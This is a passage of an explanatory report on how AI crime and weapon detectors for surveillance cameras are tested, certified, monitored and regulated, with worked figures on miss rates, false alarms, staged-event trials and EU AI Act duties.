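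A model's accuracy figures don't reflect coverage failures, because tests of recall use pictures in which the gun is visible. Suppose software recognises 95% of visible guns but runs on only a quarter of a school's cameras, and a gun is equally likely to appear in front of any camera. The software would then detect about 24% of the guns that the school's cameras film. The Maryland Center for School Safety found that school systems typically select only some of each school's cameras for the software, and reported licence costs of $100 to $300 per camera per year.

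Full coverage might not have prevented the shooting either. Omnilert believes the gunman kept the pistol hidden until he began to shoot, and Undark reports that he fired ten shots within 17 seconds. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Omnilert's chief executive said the technology usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after it detects a weapon, so the shooting could have ended before anyone responded. An alert might still have told staff and police where to go and brought medical help sooner.

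### The student with a bag of chips

Nine months later, the same company's software raised a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A student who had been eating a bag of Doritos was sitting outside with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the bag.

The person checking the alert had not made a mistake. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

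- **7:04 p.m.** The software sent the alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Safety staff reviewed it and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

Fifteen people had received the notification. According to the state inspector general for education, whose report The Baltimore Banner describes, the principal opened the video from a text message, enlarged the picture and didn't notice the cancellation until after speaking to police. The review had correctly cancelled the alert, but the district had also sent the unreviewed alert to people who could act on it.

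The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, while the company had blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software considers only objects, not race or gender. The student is Black, and his grandfather rejects that finding. Software that ignores race can still make more errors with some groups than with others, and only a count of its errors by group would show whether this software does.

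Baltimore County staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to notify the police. If staff mishandle one false alarm in 1,000, a district with 3,000 false alarms can expect to mishandle three. Lowering the alert threshold enough to double the false alarms would raise that to six. The harm to a student can be lasting. The grandfather told the Banner that the student was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped him.

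The Kenwood case shows the harm each extra false alarm can do, though no source suggests that anyone had lowered a threshold there. At Antioch, according to Omnilert, the gun was not in the picture, so a lower threshold would not have helped. The relevant change would have been to have more cameras running the software, and the Nashville district has since made that change.

Better handling of alerts can reduce the harm from false alarms without causing more misses. A security official in a district near Baltimore County that uses the same software told the inspector general that his district had never had a false alarm as serious as Kenwood's. According to SecurityInfoWatch, he attributed this to sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals.

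### Evidence that detectors have prevented harm

The magazine Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI weapon detection has prevented a shooting in a school or other real setting. Beidi Dong, a George Mason University criminologist who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the subject, told the magazine that the algorithms work well scientifically, but nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world. The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that weapon detection systems reduce incidents.

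The guns detected in Nashville schools after the Antioch shooting are evidence for searching people at the door, and they don't show that software on cameras works. SecurityInfoWatch writes that Nashville installed a "similar system" across the district after the shooting, and that it had detected at least six guns by March 2026. But Hoodline (2026) attributes the six guns to Evolv scanners, which people walk through at the entrance. NewsChannel 5's *Metro Nashville schools to install weapons detection systems in all middle schools* confirms that the district chose Evolv scanners for its high schools after the shooting.

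ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That count doesn't show how many of the guns were real, how many the software missed or whether anyone would have come to harm. A Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert's system "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the public statement doesn't describe them. In Maryland, seven school systems reported that weapon detection had made their schools safer, and some cited large reductions in weapons. Only four of the 24 school systems used AI on camera feeds, so at least three of those seven reports must be about metal detectors or other equipment.

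The software may have prevented some violence despite these gaps. If an alert leads a guard to stop someone with a gun, nobody can know whether that person would have fired it, and school shootings are too rare for a single district to measure a change. Fights are common enough to study, so a city could compare how quickly help arrives and how badly people are hurt at similar sites with and without a detector.

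Schools are adopting the technology anyway. SecurityInfoWatch cites a May 2026 survey by the EdWeek Research Center in which about a quarter of US school districts said they used AI on their cameras to flag weapons or fights.

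## Tests of complete systems: certification schemes and public trials

A school or city choosing a detector can ask whether it has passed an independent test. Unlike research benchmarks, these tests run the finished product with its threshold already set, and testers count events and alarms instead of scoring frames. Each test needs a pass mark, a time limit for the alarm, rules for counting false alarms, and footage labelled with the start time of each event.

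### How the i-LIDS tests count alarms

The UK government's i-LIDS tests are a useful example because most of their rules are public. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), a guide for manufacturers, describes five event-detection scenarios: abandoned bags in an underground station, illegally parked vehicles, people using a doorway, people between two security fences (the "sterile zone"), and people or boats approaching a site filmed with thermal or infrared cameras. None of these required software to recognise a fight or a robbery, so a pass was mainly evidence that a system could raise alarms for intrusion, abandoned bags and illegal parking.

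Manufacturers could develop their products on two sets of footage, while government scientists kept a third set secret for the test. Most sets lasted about 24 hours and included events performed by actors. The manufacturer lent its equipment to the testers, who played the secret footage into it as a live signal and logged each alarm it sent through an electrical relay. The test therefore covered everything from the incoming video signal to the alarm, but not the buyer's cameras, network or operators.

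The product had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm. Any later alarm counted as false, so an alarm after 12 seconds would have added both a missed event and a false alarm. The testers logged at most one false alarm every five seconds, or 720 an hour. Rashidi's count of 26,406 false alarms an hour, which treated every flagged frame as an alarm, would have been impossible under this rule.

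The definition of an event also affects how quickly the software must raise an alarm. An abandoned bag counted as an event only after its owner had been gone for more than 60 seconds, so the software could pass even if it raised the alarm about 70 seconds after the owner walked away.

According to a notice on the download page for the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) User Guide* (2011), the government no longer distributed the library's footage as of 30 November 2014, but the testing company BRE continued to offer evaluations against the sterile-zone scenarios. The government has since withdrawn the guide.

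### The weight given to a missed event

The i-LIDS score combines recall R and precision P, but it doesn't always give them equal weight:

F = (1 + α)RP / (R + αP)

The Home Office calls α the "recall bias". When α is 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. Increasing α shifts weight from precision to recall. The testers used a small α for products that alert an operator, and a very large one for products that only decide which footage to record, because false alarms matter less for recording.

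Two hypothetical products are tested on abandoned baggage. Product A has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%, while product B has a recall of 60% and a precision of 90%. For live alerts, where α is 0.35, B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.66, even though B misses 40% of bags. For recording, where α is 35, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.61, as A misses only 10% of bags.

A manufacturer had to report a score of at least 0.7 on the public test footage before it could enter the official test. The last column of the table shows the lowest recall that could reach this score for live alerts if the product raised no false alarms.

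| Scenario | α for live alerts | α for recording | Lowest recall for a live score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned baggage | 0.35 | 35 | 38% |
| Doorway | 0.5 | 24 | 44% |
| Parked vehicle | 0.55 | 60 | 45% |
| Sterile zone | 0.65 | 75 | 48% |

A product could therefore enter the sterile-zone test while missing about half of all intruders. The Home Office warned that the mark for approval was considerably stricter, but kept it secret. If the mark had been 0.9, a product with no false alarms could still have passed with a recall of 78%. Buyers who knew only that a product had passed could not work out its miss rate.

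As with benchmark results, precision falls when events are rarer than in the test. Suppose that 24 hours of test footage contain 100 intrusions, and a product catches 90 of them and raises ten false alarms. Its recall and precision are both 90%. At a site with one intrusion a year, the same product would raise about 3,650 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 4,000 would be genuine. False alarms per hour would be more useful to the buyer than precision.

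The testers also allowed manufacturers to tune a separate channel of the product for each camera view. This is reasonable if the supplier does the same for every customer, but if a local installer keeps the factory settings, the buyer may get much worse results than those in the test.

### South Korea's 90% pass mark

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) certifies CCTV software for a wider range of events, including some that are clearly crimes. *AI 기반 지능형 CCTV 이상행위 탐지 성능 개선 방안*, a Korean paper on improving the detection of abnormal behaviour, lists intrusion, loitering, abandonment, fighting, arson and people collapsing among the scheme's general categories. About 140 companies held a certificate in October 2023.

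KISA's test videos last up to ten minutes and show staged events. The paper describes filming in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, at six times of day, with cameras at short, medium and long range. It also argues that loitering is hard to define, since a person who walks around or often visits a place isn't necessarily loitering. A detector could pass the test by learning how KISA's actors loiter and still mistake people waiting for a bus for loiterers.

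The time limit is similar to that of i-LIDS. The telecoms company LG Uplus describes the rules in *LG유플러스, U+지능형CCTV, 침입·배회·방화 분야 KISA 인증 완료* (2020), which announces its own certificates for intrusion, loitering and arson. An alarm counts if it comes between two seconds before the event and ten seconds after it, and a product passes if its detection is at least 90% accurate. Asia Economy's *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing* gives the same pass mark for another company.

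A ten-second limit is hard for some working systems to meet. YUTELA took an average of 15.4 seconds to deliver a behaviour alert at the dining complex, although this included sending the alert to the user's device. A laboratory test that stops timing when the software raises its alarm does not measure that step.

Passing a test with a 90% threshold is stronger evidence when the test contains more events. Suppose a category has 30 events and a product must detect at least 27 of them to pass. A product with a true recall of 80% would pass about 12% of the time by luck, and one with a true recall of 90% would fail about 35% of the time. If a company could enter the weaker product three times, with new footage each time, its chance of passing at least once would rise to about 32%. A buyer should therefore ask how many events the test contained and how many attempts the company made.

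A buyer also needs to know how many false alarms a system raises, which a pass mark of 90% doesn't show. Short videos of staged events are a poor way to measure this, because many false alarms have rare causes, such as a spider on the lens or a delivery at an unusual hour.

### Miss rates at a fixed level of false alarms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports misses more directly in its Activities in Extended Video (ActEV) evaluations. ActEV is a research competition, not a certification scheme, and its rules forbid participants from advertising their standing. *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* (Godil, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a round in which ten teams submitted software. NIST ran it on its own computers, using 140 hours of video that the teams had not seen.

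The video came from a training site where more than 100 actors performed scripted and unscripted scenes. The software had to find 37 activities, most of them ordinary, such as opening a door or talking on the phone. Theft and abandoning a package were the closest to crime, and there was no category for fighting.

ActEV calculates the miss rate from whole occurrences of an activity, not from frames. It measures false alarms by their duration:

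false-alarm time = time wrongly reported as the activity / time without the activity

If an hour of video contains one two-minute theft, software that wrongly reports a theft for 2.9 of the other 58 minutes has a false-alarm time of 5%. If it reports two thefts at once when there is only one, the extra report also adds to the false-alarm time.

The main result is the average miss rate as the threshold falls and false-alarm time rises from 0% to 20%:

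average miss rate = (1/0.2) ∫₀⁰·² m(x) dx

Here m(x) is the miss rate at a false-alarm time of x. The best team, from the University of Central Florida, averaged 37% over the 37 activities, and the next two averaged 39% and 41%. Across all teams, theft and abandoned packages were among the hardest activities to detect, which fits the evidence from newer models that theft has fewer visual clues than most events.

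These averages probably understate how much the software would miss in a control room, because they include false-alarm times of up to 20%, or 12 minutes of false reports per hour for a single activity. For example, software might miss 80% of thefts when false-alarm time is below 5%, and 30% of thefts when it is higher. Its average would be (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3) / 0.2, or 42.5%, but it would miss 80% at any setting an operator could tolerate.

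The results are also from 2020, so they don't show what current software can do. NIST ran a later round in 2024, which reported the miss rate at a fixed 0.1 false alarms per minute. This measure is easier to interpret, but it still allows six false alarms an hour, 60 times the rate in the hypothetical city with 1,000 cameras. The teams reported their own results, on the same test footage as in 2022. Godil and colleagues had earlier argued for secret footage because organizers of other competitions had to trust participants not to inspect the test set.

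### Late detections and unfamiliar sites

ActEV is more lenient than i-LIDS about timing. *ActEV 2021 Sequestered Data Leaderboard (SDL) Evaluation Plan* (Lee, Fiscus and colleagues, 2021) usually requires a detection to overlap the real activity by only one second. If a theft lasts 20 seconds, a detection that starts in the 19th second can count as correct. The software could also process all the footage before reporting any detections. These rules suit an investigator searching recordings, but a good result under them doesn't show that the software could alert anyone in time.

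The 2021 round tested performance in new places more strictly. Part of it used sites the developers had not seen, which NIST described as the focus of the evaluation. The software also had to detect some activities there that developers had not been told about in advance. It received a written description and at least one example clip of each, and had up to ten hours to train itself. A buyer installing software at a new site faces a similar problem, whereas i-LIDS manufacturers knew the camera views in advance.

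Participants could submit new software every week. Even if the footage stays secret, a team can keep the changes that raise its score and drop the others, gradually fitting its software to the test. A certification scheme can reduce this risk by limiting attempts or replacing the footage.

### A new international standard

In February 2026, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62676-6, part of its standard *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*. It gives manufacturers and test laboratories a common standard for testing and grading software that analyses surveillance video.

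The standard separates simple capabilities, such as detecting that an object has stopped or changed direction, from complex ones that combine several clues. The complex ones include detecting loitering, a person on the ground, an abandoned bag, an explosion, a fire and a possible vehicle attack. The published summary doesn't list fighting, robbery or shoplifting, so a good grade may be weak evidence of how well a product recognises those crimes.

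The standard also grades the difficulty of the test conditions, such as bad weather, a shaking camera or a partly hidden target. This could help buyers, because a product's grade is useful only if they know the conditions in which it was tested. A product that detects intruders in a clear indoor scene may fail outdoors at night.

The contents list of SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the standard, shows that the standard draws on earlier schemes. It includes scenario definitions from i-LIDS and a scoring method contributed by South Korea. An annex covers using an LED monitor as a test target. Testers could use one to show the same footage to cameras with built-in software, which would also test the lens and sensor.

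The European standards body CENELEC approved the text in March 2026. Its members have until 30 April 2027 to adopt it and until 30 April 2029 to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption doesn't oblige manufacturers to have their products tested, but a city could require a test in its contract.

### Evasion and sabotage in the tests

Of these schemes, i-LIDS has the clearest test of evasion. The people in its sterile-zone footage walk and run, but also crawl, roll and drag themselves along the ground. The footage includes possible causes of false alarms, such as rabbits, foxes, insects on the lens and shadows through the fence.

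Including these movements in the test doesn't guarantee that an approved product can detect them. If a tenth of the intruders crawl, a product that misses every crawling intruder and catches everyone else has a recall of 90%. Someone trying to get past the fence would choose to crawl. The i-LIDS footage comes with a record of how each intruder moved, so the testers could have reported recall for each type of movement.

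The other schemes seem to test evasion less, or not at all. KISA's event categories don't include interference with the system, and neither the task nor the metrics in ActEV involve an attacker. No heading in the IEC standard mentions adversarial manipulation. Judging by the heading alone, its test for "video abnormality detection" may cover faults such as a blocked or blurred picture.

None of these schemes appears to test for adversarial perturbations, frozen feeds or poisoned training data. Leaving out perturbations is understandable, since an attacker needs access to the video stream to use one. Leaving out frozen feeds is harder to understand, because freezing a feed takes little skill. A laboratory that already plays recorded footage into a product could easily test for this by repeating one frame for a minute and checking whether the product reports a fault.

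### Counting misses on live cameras

Public trials, such as those at the Paris 2024 Olympics, at Willesden Green station in London and in Mannheim, run software on live cameras among people who are not acting. They can reveal problems that laboratory tests leave out, including badly placed cameras, overloaded networks and operators who ignore alerts. But missed crimes are hard to count because nobody knows in advance how many crimes will take place in front of the cameras.

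Precision is fairly easy to measure in a trial, as long as whoever checks the alerts records every decision. But the figure is the same whether the software missed no fights or 50.

The most direct way to count misses is to watch the footage that raised no alert. YUTELA's field trial produced 5,270 hours of video. One person watching one feed at normal speed for 35 hours a week would need almost three years to watch it all. Playing the video faster would save time, but the reviewer might miss a quick theft.

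Reviewers also overlook events, as the CCTV operators tested by Donald and colleagues did. Having two people watch the same footage independently gives an estimate of what both have missed. If one finds A incidents, the other finds B, and C of these are the same, the estimated total is:

N = AB / C

If one reviewer finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15 and they have ten in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so both have missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because an incident in a dark corner is hard for both reviewers to see. Adding reviewers would not reveal crimes that took place outside the camera's view.

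Watching a random sample takes less time but leaves a lot of uncertainty when crimes are rare. Suppose that software catches five crimes in a trial, and reviewers watch a random fifth of the remaining footage without finding another. Each missed crime had an 80% chance of falling outside the sample, so if there were 13, the chance that all of them did would be 0.8¹³, or about 5%. The reviewers' result is therefore barely compatible with 13 missed crimes, which would put recall at only 5/18, or 28%.

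Reviewers can find more misses per hour by starting with unflagged clips that scored just below the threshold. This shows what a slightly lower threshold would have caught. It won't reveal crimes that received very low scores, which are likely to include those hidden by darkness, a pillar or a frozen feed. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of the low-scoring footage for these.

The alternative is to stage events in front of the live cameras, so the organisers know exactly how many occurred. Yao and colleagues did something close to this when they triggered each type of anomaly 15 times at each site to measure delays. The same exercise can measure recall, but 15 events give only a rough estimate. Software that detected all 15 could still have a true recall as low as about 82%, since at that recall it would have about a 5% chance of detecting them all (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

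Staged events at the site test its cameras, network and staff together. The organisers can have actors stand behind a pillar, cover a lens or act out the event while the feed is frozen, which would test conditions that the certification schemes leave out. Operators should not know when these events will happen, or they may watch more carefully than usual. Someone has to be able to call off a police response before officers reach the actors.

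Actors pull their punches and tend to face the camera, so recall on staged fights may not match recall on real ones. Repeating some staged events with different actors, clothing and positions would show how much recall depends on how the events are staged. Reviewers can also check ordinary footage from the trial to see whether the real incidents resemble the staged ones.

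## The assurance needed before and during deployment

A station or city needs more than a certificate or a good AUC before relying on a crime detector. Safety engineers use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), published by the University of York, sets out a method for building assurance cases for machine-learning software. The method has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument, and a bad result can send the developers back to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians, and reports that the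 process produces 34 items of evidence. There seems to be no published equivalent for a crime detector.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component of a crime detector, and it takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from elsewhere. An assessor could have made a flawless AMLAS argument about the software at Antioch High School without finding that, by the supplier's account, the cafeteria camera pointed at the wrong part of the room. AMLAS also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before use, so it fits less well if a detector retrains itself on live footage or if a buyer uses a general video-language model that was not trained for the task.

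### An example case for a railway station

The table outlines a case for a hypothetical station with 40 cameras, a staffed control room, and about one fight or assault a week. The figures are illustrative.

| Part of the case | Entry for the station |
|---|---|
| Claim | In at least 90% of fights and assaults, an alert showing the right camera reaches the control room within 20 seconds of the first blow, with no more than ten false alarms a day |
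| Conditions of use | The 40 listed cameras, 20 hours a day, wherever a person appears at least 80 pixels tall; lifts and toilets are outside the claim |
| Test evidence | Staged events at the station, at different places, times of day and crowd levels |
| Attack evidence | A separate trial of each tactic open to a passenger, a vandal, an intruder or an insider |
| Monitoring | Four unannounced drills a month, review of unflagged footage, and comparison with police and staff records |
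| Fallback | A fault alarm within one minute, after which a person watches the feed or patrols the area |
| Changes | No new model, threshold, prompt or camera setting goes live before it passes a fixed set of tests |

Without the limit on false alarms, a detector that flagged everything would satisfy the claim. Even with the limit, only about one alert in 80 would be genuine. The case must also define "fight", for example as one person hitting, kicking or dragging another. If shoving also counts, the same software may have a much higher miss rate.

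Hawkins and colleagues then ask developers to turn requirements for the whole system into requirements for the model. In their driving example, the car must identify pedestrians near a crossing. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

At the station, the model has to make up for losses elsewhere. If the cameras have a clear view of 97% of incidents and the system is running 98% of the time, the model's recall must be at least:

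0.90 / (0.97 × 0.98) = 94.7%

If the claim also required an operator to act, and operators acted on 90% of true alerts, the required recall would be 105%. No model could achieve that, so the station would have to improve the operators' response or lower its target.

### How low the miss rate should be

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the acceptable level of risk can be set using existing safety standards, the performance of an existing system, or the views of experts and users. For a crime detector, the first two can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

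IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It covers protective functions such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. If a function is rarely needed, the standard's lowest integrity level requires it to fail in fewer than one in ten demands. A detector that misses 30% of events fails three times as often as that limit allows. Engineers also express this as a risk reduction factor:

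risk reduction = 1 / probability of failure on demand

The lowest level requires a factor of more than 10. A miss rate of 30% gives 3.3.

This comparison is only an analogy. The standard's figures mostly describe equipment that has broken down by the time it is needed, whereas a detector that misses a fight in the dark may be working as designed. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards of this kind. A shutdown system can also prevent an explosion, while an alert only brings help sooner. Finally, a fight a week is a frequent demand, and for functions needed more than once a year, IEC 61508 sets limits on dangerous failures per hour. Missing 30% of 52 incidents a year means about 16 misses, or 0.0018 an hour, roughly 180 times the limit for the lowest level.

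A station could argue that other safeguards make up for the misses, since passengers and staff also report fights. If the detector misses 30% of incidents and people fail to report half, multiplying the two suggests that 15% go unnoticed. That assumes the two kinds of failure are independent, but both are more likely on an empty platform at night. Suppose half of all incidents happen in the busy concourse, where the detector misses 10% and people fail to report 10%. The other half happen on quiet platforms, where the detector misses 50% and people fail to report 90%. The averages are still 30% and 50%, but the share that goes unnoticed is:

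0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9) = 23%

The detector looks much better when compared with the existing arrangement. If one operator can watch ten of the 40 feeds and notices half of the incidents on them, the control room now catches 12.5% of incidents. A detector with a recall of 40% would catch more than three times as many, even though it would miss six incidents in ten.

The right comparison depends on how the station will use the detector. If it keeps its staff and patrols and adds alerts, doing better than today is a reasonable standard. If it leaves platforms unstaffed because the detector monitors them, people will depend on the software as they would on a safety system, and the stricter target makes more sense. Published results give little reason to expect a current product to catch 90% of fights with only ten false alarms a day. In tests by Benschop and colleagues, even the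 model that missed the fewest fights flagged a fifth of the normal clips.

### How many staged events a test needs

If a detector's true miss rate is p, the chance that it detects every one of n independent events is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, a test with no misses needs enough events to make that chance less than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 10%, this gives 29 events, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. For 1%, it gives 299. A test that allows for some misses needs to be larger:

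| Misses in the test | Events needed to support a miss rate below 10% | Events needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they stage 29 events and extend the test to 46 if they see one miss, a detector with a true miss rate of 10% has about a 7% chance of passing, because it gets two opportunities.

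Staging the same fight 29 times doesn't produce 29 independent events. If the testers act out five scenes six times each, and the result depends only on the scene, they have tested only five events. Detecting all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

The result is also an average over the test conditions, but the miss rate in the underpass matters more to a passenger who is attacked there. If testers spread 299 events evenly over 13 areas of the station, with 23 in each, and the system misses none, the average miss rate is probably below 1%. The evidence for any one area supports only a miss rate below about 12%.

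### Why attackers need a separate argument

An average is a poor guide to what happens when someone chooses the conditions. If w is the share of incidents that happen in each condition and m is the miss rate there, then:

average miss rate = Σ wm

miss rate for an attacker who knows the worst condition = the largest m

Suppose a kiosk hides 0.5% of the positions where a fight could start, and the detector catches every fight elsewhere. The average miss rate is 0.5%, so a test result supporting a rate below 1% would be correct. But anyone who knows about the kiosk can fight behind it and go undetected every time. A test of 299 random events would have a 22% chance of including none behind the kiosk.

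More random tests would not solve this, because the attacker does not choose a position at random. The assurance case needs a list of possible attackers, a trial of what each could do, and a separate result for each trial. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness. A crime detector must be robust to people who want it to fail, as well as to rain and poor light.

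NIST has published a taxonomy that helps to make the list of attackers systematic. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The classes include data poisoning and evasion, which manipulates the input to a finished model. Applied to the station, with some cruder tactics added, the taxonomy gives a list like this:

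| Attacker | Capability | Knowledge needed | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Chooses the place, time and clothing | Where the cameras are | Actors try to stage a fight without causing an alert |
| Vandal | Reaches or blocks a camera | None | Testers cover and turn each type of camera |
| Intruder on the network | Freezes, replaces or alters the video | From none to full knowledge of the model | Testers freeze and replay feeds, and test signed video with altered pixels |
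| Insider | Changes a threshold or switches off a camera | How the system works | A manager makes an unannounced change and checks who notices |
| Supplier of training footage | Adds mislabelled examples | How the developer trains the model | Auditors trace where the footage and labels came from and recheck a sample |

The station should report the worst result for each tactic, because an average over all tactics would hide a weakness that an attacker could use every time. The report should also state how much time and information the testers had. If two people found a blind spot in an afternoon, an offender who uses the station daily could find it too.

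Even a good result supports only a limited claim, for example that a named team with two weeks and no inside knowledge could not hide a staged fight. It can't rule out tactics that nobody tried. The tests of defences showed that a better attack can overturn an earlier result, so the station should repeat these trials when researchers publish a relevant new method.

### Monitoring that can reveal misses

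Tests run before the station opens can't show whether the detector still works a year later, and neither can the detector's alert records. The station needs other ways to find events the detector missed.

In staged drills, actors perform four events a month in front of live cameras, without warning the operators. If two or more misses in a month trigger an investigation, a miss rate that is still 10% would trigger one in about 5% of months. A rate that has risen to 40% would trigger one in about 52% of months, so the station would typically discover the problem within two months. The software can also process a stored clip of a fight every day, which is cheaper and would reveal a changed threshold but doesn't test the camera.

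Reviewing random samples of unflagged footage is useful for finding common problems, such as a new advertising board that blocks a view, but it is a very slow way to find missed fights. The 40 cameras record about 24,000 hours a month. With one incident a week and a miss rate of 30%, that footage would contain about 1.3 missed incidents. A reviewer who watched 40 randomly chosen hours every month would find one about every 38 years.

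The reviewer will find more missed incidents by concentrating on the places and times with the most violence. If 30% of incidents happen in 1% of the footage, such as weekend nights on two platforms, a reviewer who spent the 40 hours there would find a miss about every 15 months. Some review has to remain random, or nobody will learn about misses in places thought to be peaceful. All of this review intrudes on privacy, because a person must watch footage of passengers who did nothing to attract attention.

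A station can estimate how many assaults the detector misses by comparing its alerts with police reports, calls from passengers, staff logs and ambulance call-outs. For each recorded assault, the station checks whether the detector raised an alert. It must leave out incidents that were recorded only because of an alert, since these inflate the result. Suppose the police record 30 assaults in a year and learned of six of them only through the detector. If the detector also flagged 15 of the other 24, its recall on independently reported incidents is 15/24, or 63%. Counting all 30 would give 21/30, or 70%.

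With only 24 incidents, the true figure could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. The measured figure may also be too high for the station as a whole, because people are more likely to report an assault in a well-lit, busy place, where the detector also has the best view. Drills on quiet platforms help to test the detector where assaults are less likely to be reported.

The assurance case should specify what the station will do if the results are bad. Otherwise, a station that has paid for the detector may keep relying on it while waiting for more data. For example, the station could restore its previous patrols if recall on reported incidents stays below 60% for a year.

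### Faults and changes

A detector misses every crime that happens while it isn't running. If the software works 95% of the time and has a recall of 80% while it works, its overall recall is 76%. Suppliers usually quote only the 80%, so the buyer should ask for both figures. The buyer should also ask when faults tend to happen, because an overloaded system is most likely to fail when the station is crowded.

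An unusually low frame rate or a run of "uncertain" answers from a video-language model can pass unnoticed, as a frozen picture can. The system should treat all three as a loss of coverage and alert the control room.

Staff must also be able to carry out the fallback. One operator can watch the feed from a single failed camera, but not 40 feeds at once. If the whole system fails on a Saturday night, the station might send staff to the platforms or close an unstaffed entrance. Hawkins and colleagues say that a safety case should consider how people provide a fallback, and should include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. An operator who hasn't watched live video for a year may be slow to notice a fight, so staff should sometimes practise with the detector switched off.

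Any change to the system can make the earlier evidence out of date. The tests of Gemini showed that rewording an instruction can cut recall sharply. A software update, stronger video compression or a privacy filter could have a similar effect. If the model runs on a supplier's cloud service, the supplier might replace it without telling the station. The contract should name the version in use and require notice of any change.

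Staging 29 new fights for each minor update would be impractical. The station could instead test every new version on a set of recorded events before release, and stage new events only after a large change or an unexpected result. It would also keep the previous version in case it needs to revert. It should replace part of the recorded set every year so that developers don't gradually tune the model to it.

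### EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but the Act sets no maximum miss rate. The supplier must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and override the system, understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias.

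These duties may not apply to many crime detectors. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list police systems that would generally not be high-risk, including software that detects weapons, and software that detects unusual behaviour such as running, raised arms or "a fighting stance" without identifying anyone. On this reading, the station's detector would be outside the high-risk rules.

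Surveillance software can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it judges what people feel or intend. The European Commission classes a police body-camera system as high-risk if it uses posture, gait and facial analysis to judge whether someone is likely to start a fight. It treats this as emotion recognition, which under the Act includes inferring intentions from biometric data. It also classes cameras as high-risk if they monitor the mood of a concert audience so that organisers can send security staff to an aggressive area.

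The difference between a "fighting stance" and an "aggressive posture" is small. A detector that flags punches probably falls in the first category, and one that warns of a fight before it starts may fall in the second. A supplier can't avoid the question by reducing people to stick figures, because the Act's definition of biometric data covers body movements even if they don't identify anyone. Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class either, because under the Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose.

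The Act also classes some "safety components" as high-risk. In its list of high-risk uses, the term applies only to critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This leaves out a fight detector in a passenger station, even though the detector is meant to protect people. However, the Commission notes that separate rules for regulated products can cover parts of rail systems.

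These guidelines are still a draft. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and the final version will not be binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act are likely to use it as a benchmark.

The dates have also changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules:

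| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition and certain police systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private station operator with an older high-risk system could therefore become subject to the rules by installing a major upgrade. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the postponement did not change the underlying duties.

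Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. The updated version of the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. That standard covers quality management, so there is still no harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness.

The high-risk list is mainly meant to protect people from unfair or intrusive decisions, which may explain why it leaves out a detector whose main danger is that a victim gets no help. Data protection law still applies to the cameras, but it sets no limit on how many assaults the software may miss. A station that wants a maximum miss rate has to put one in the contract.

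### Rules in the UK, South Korea and the United States

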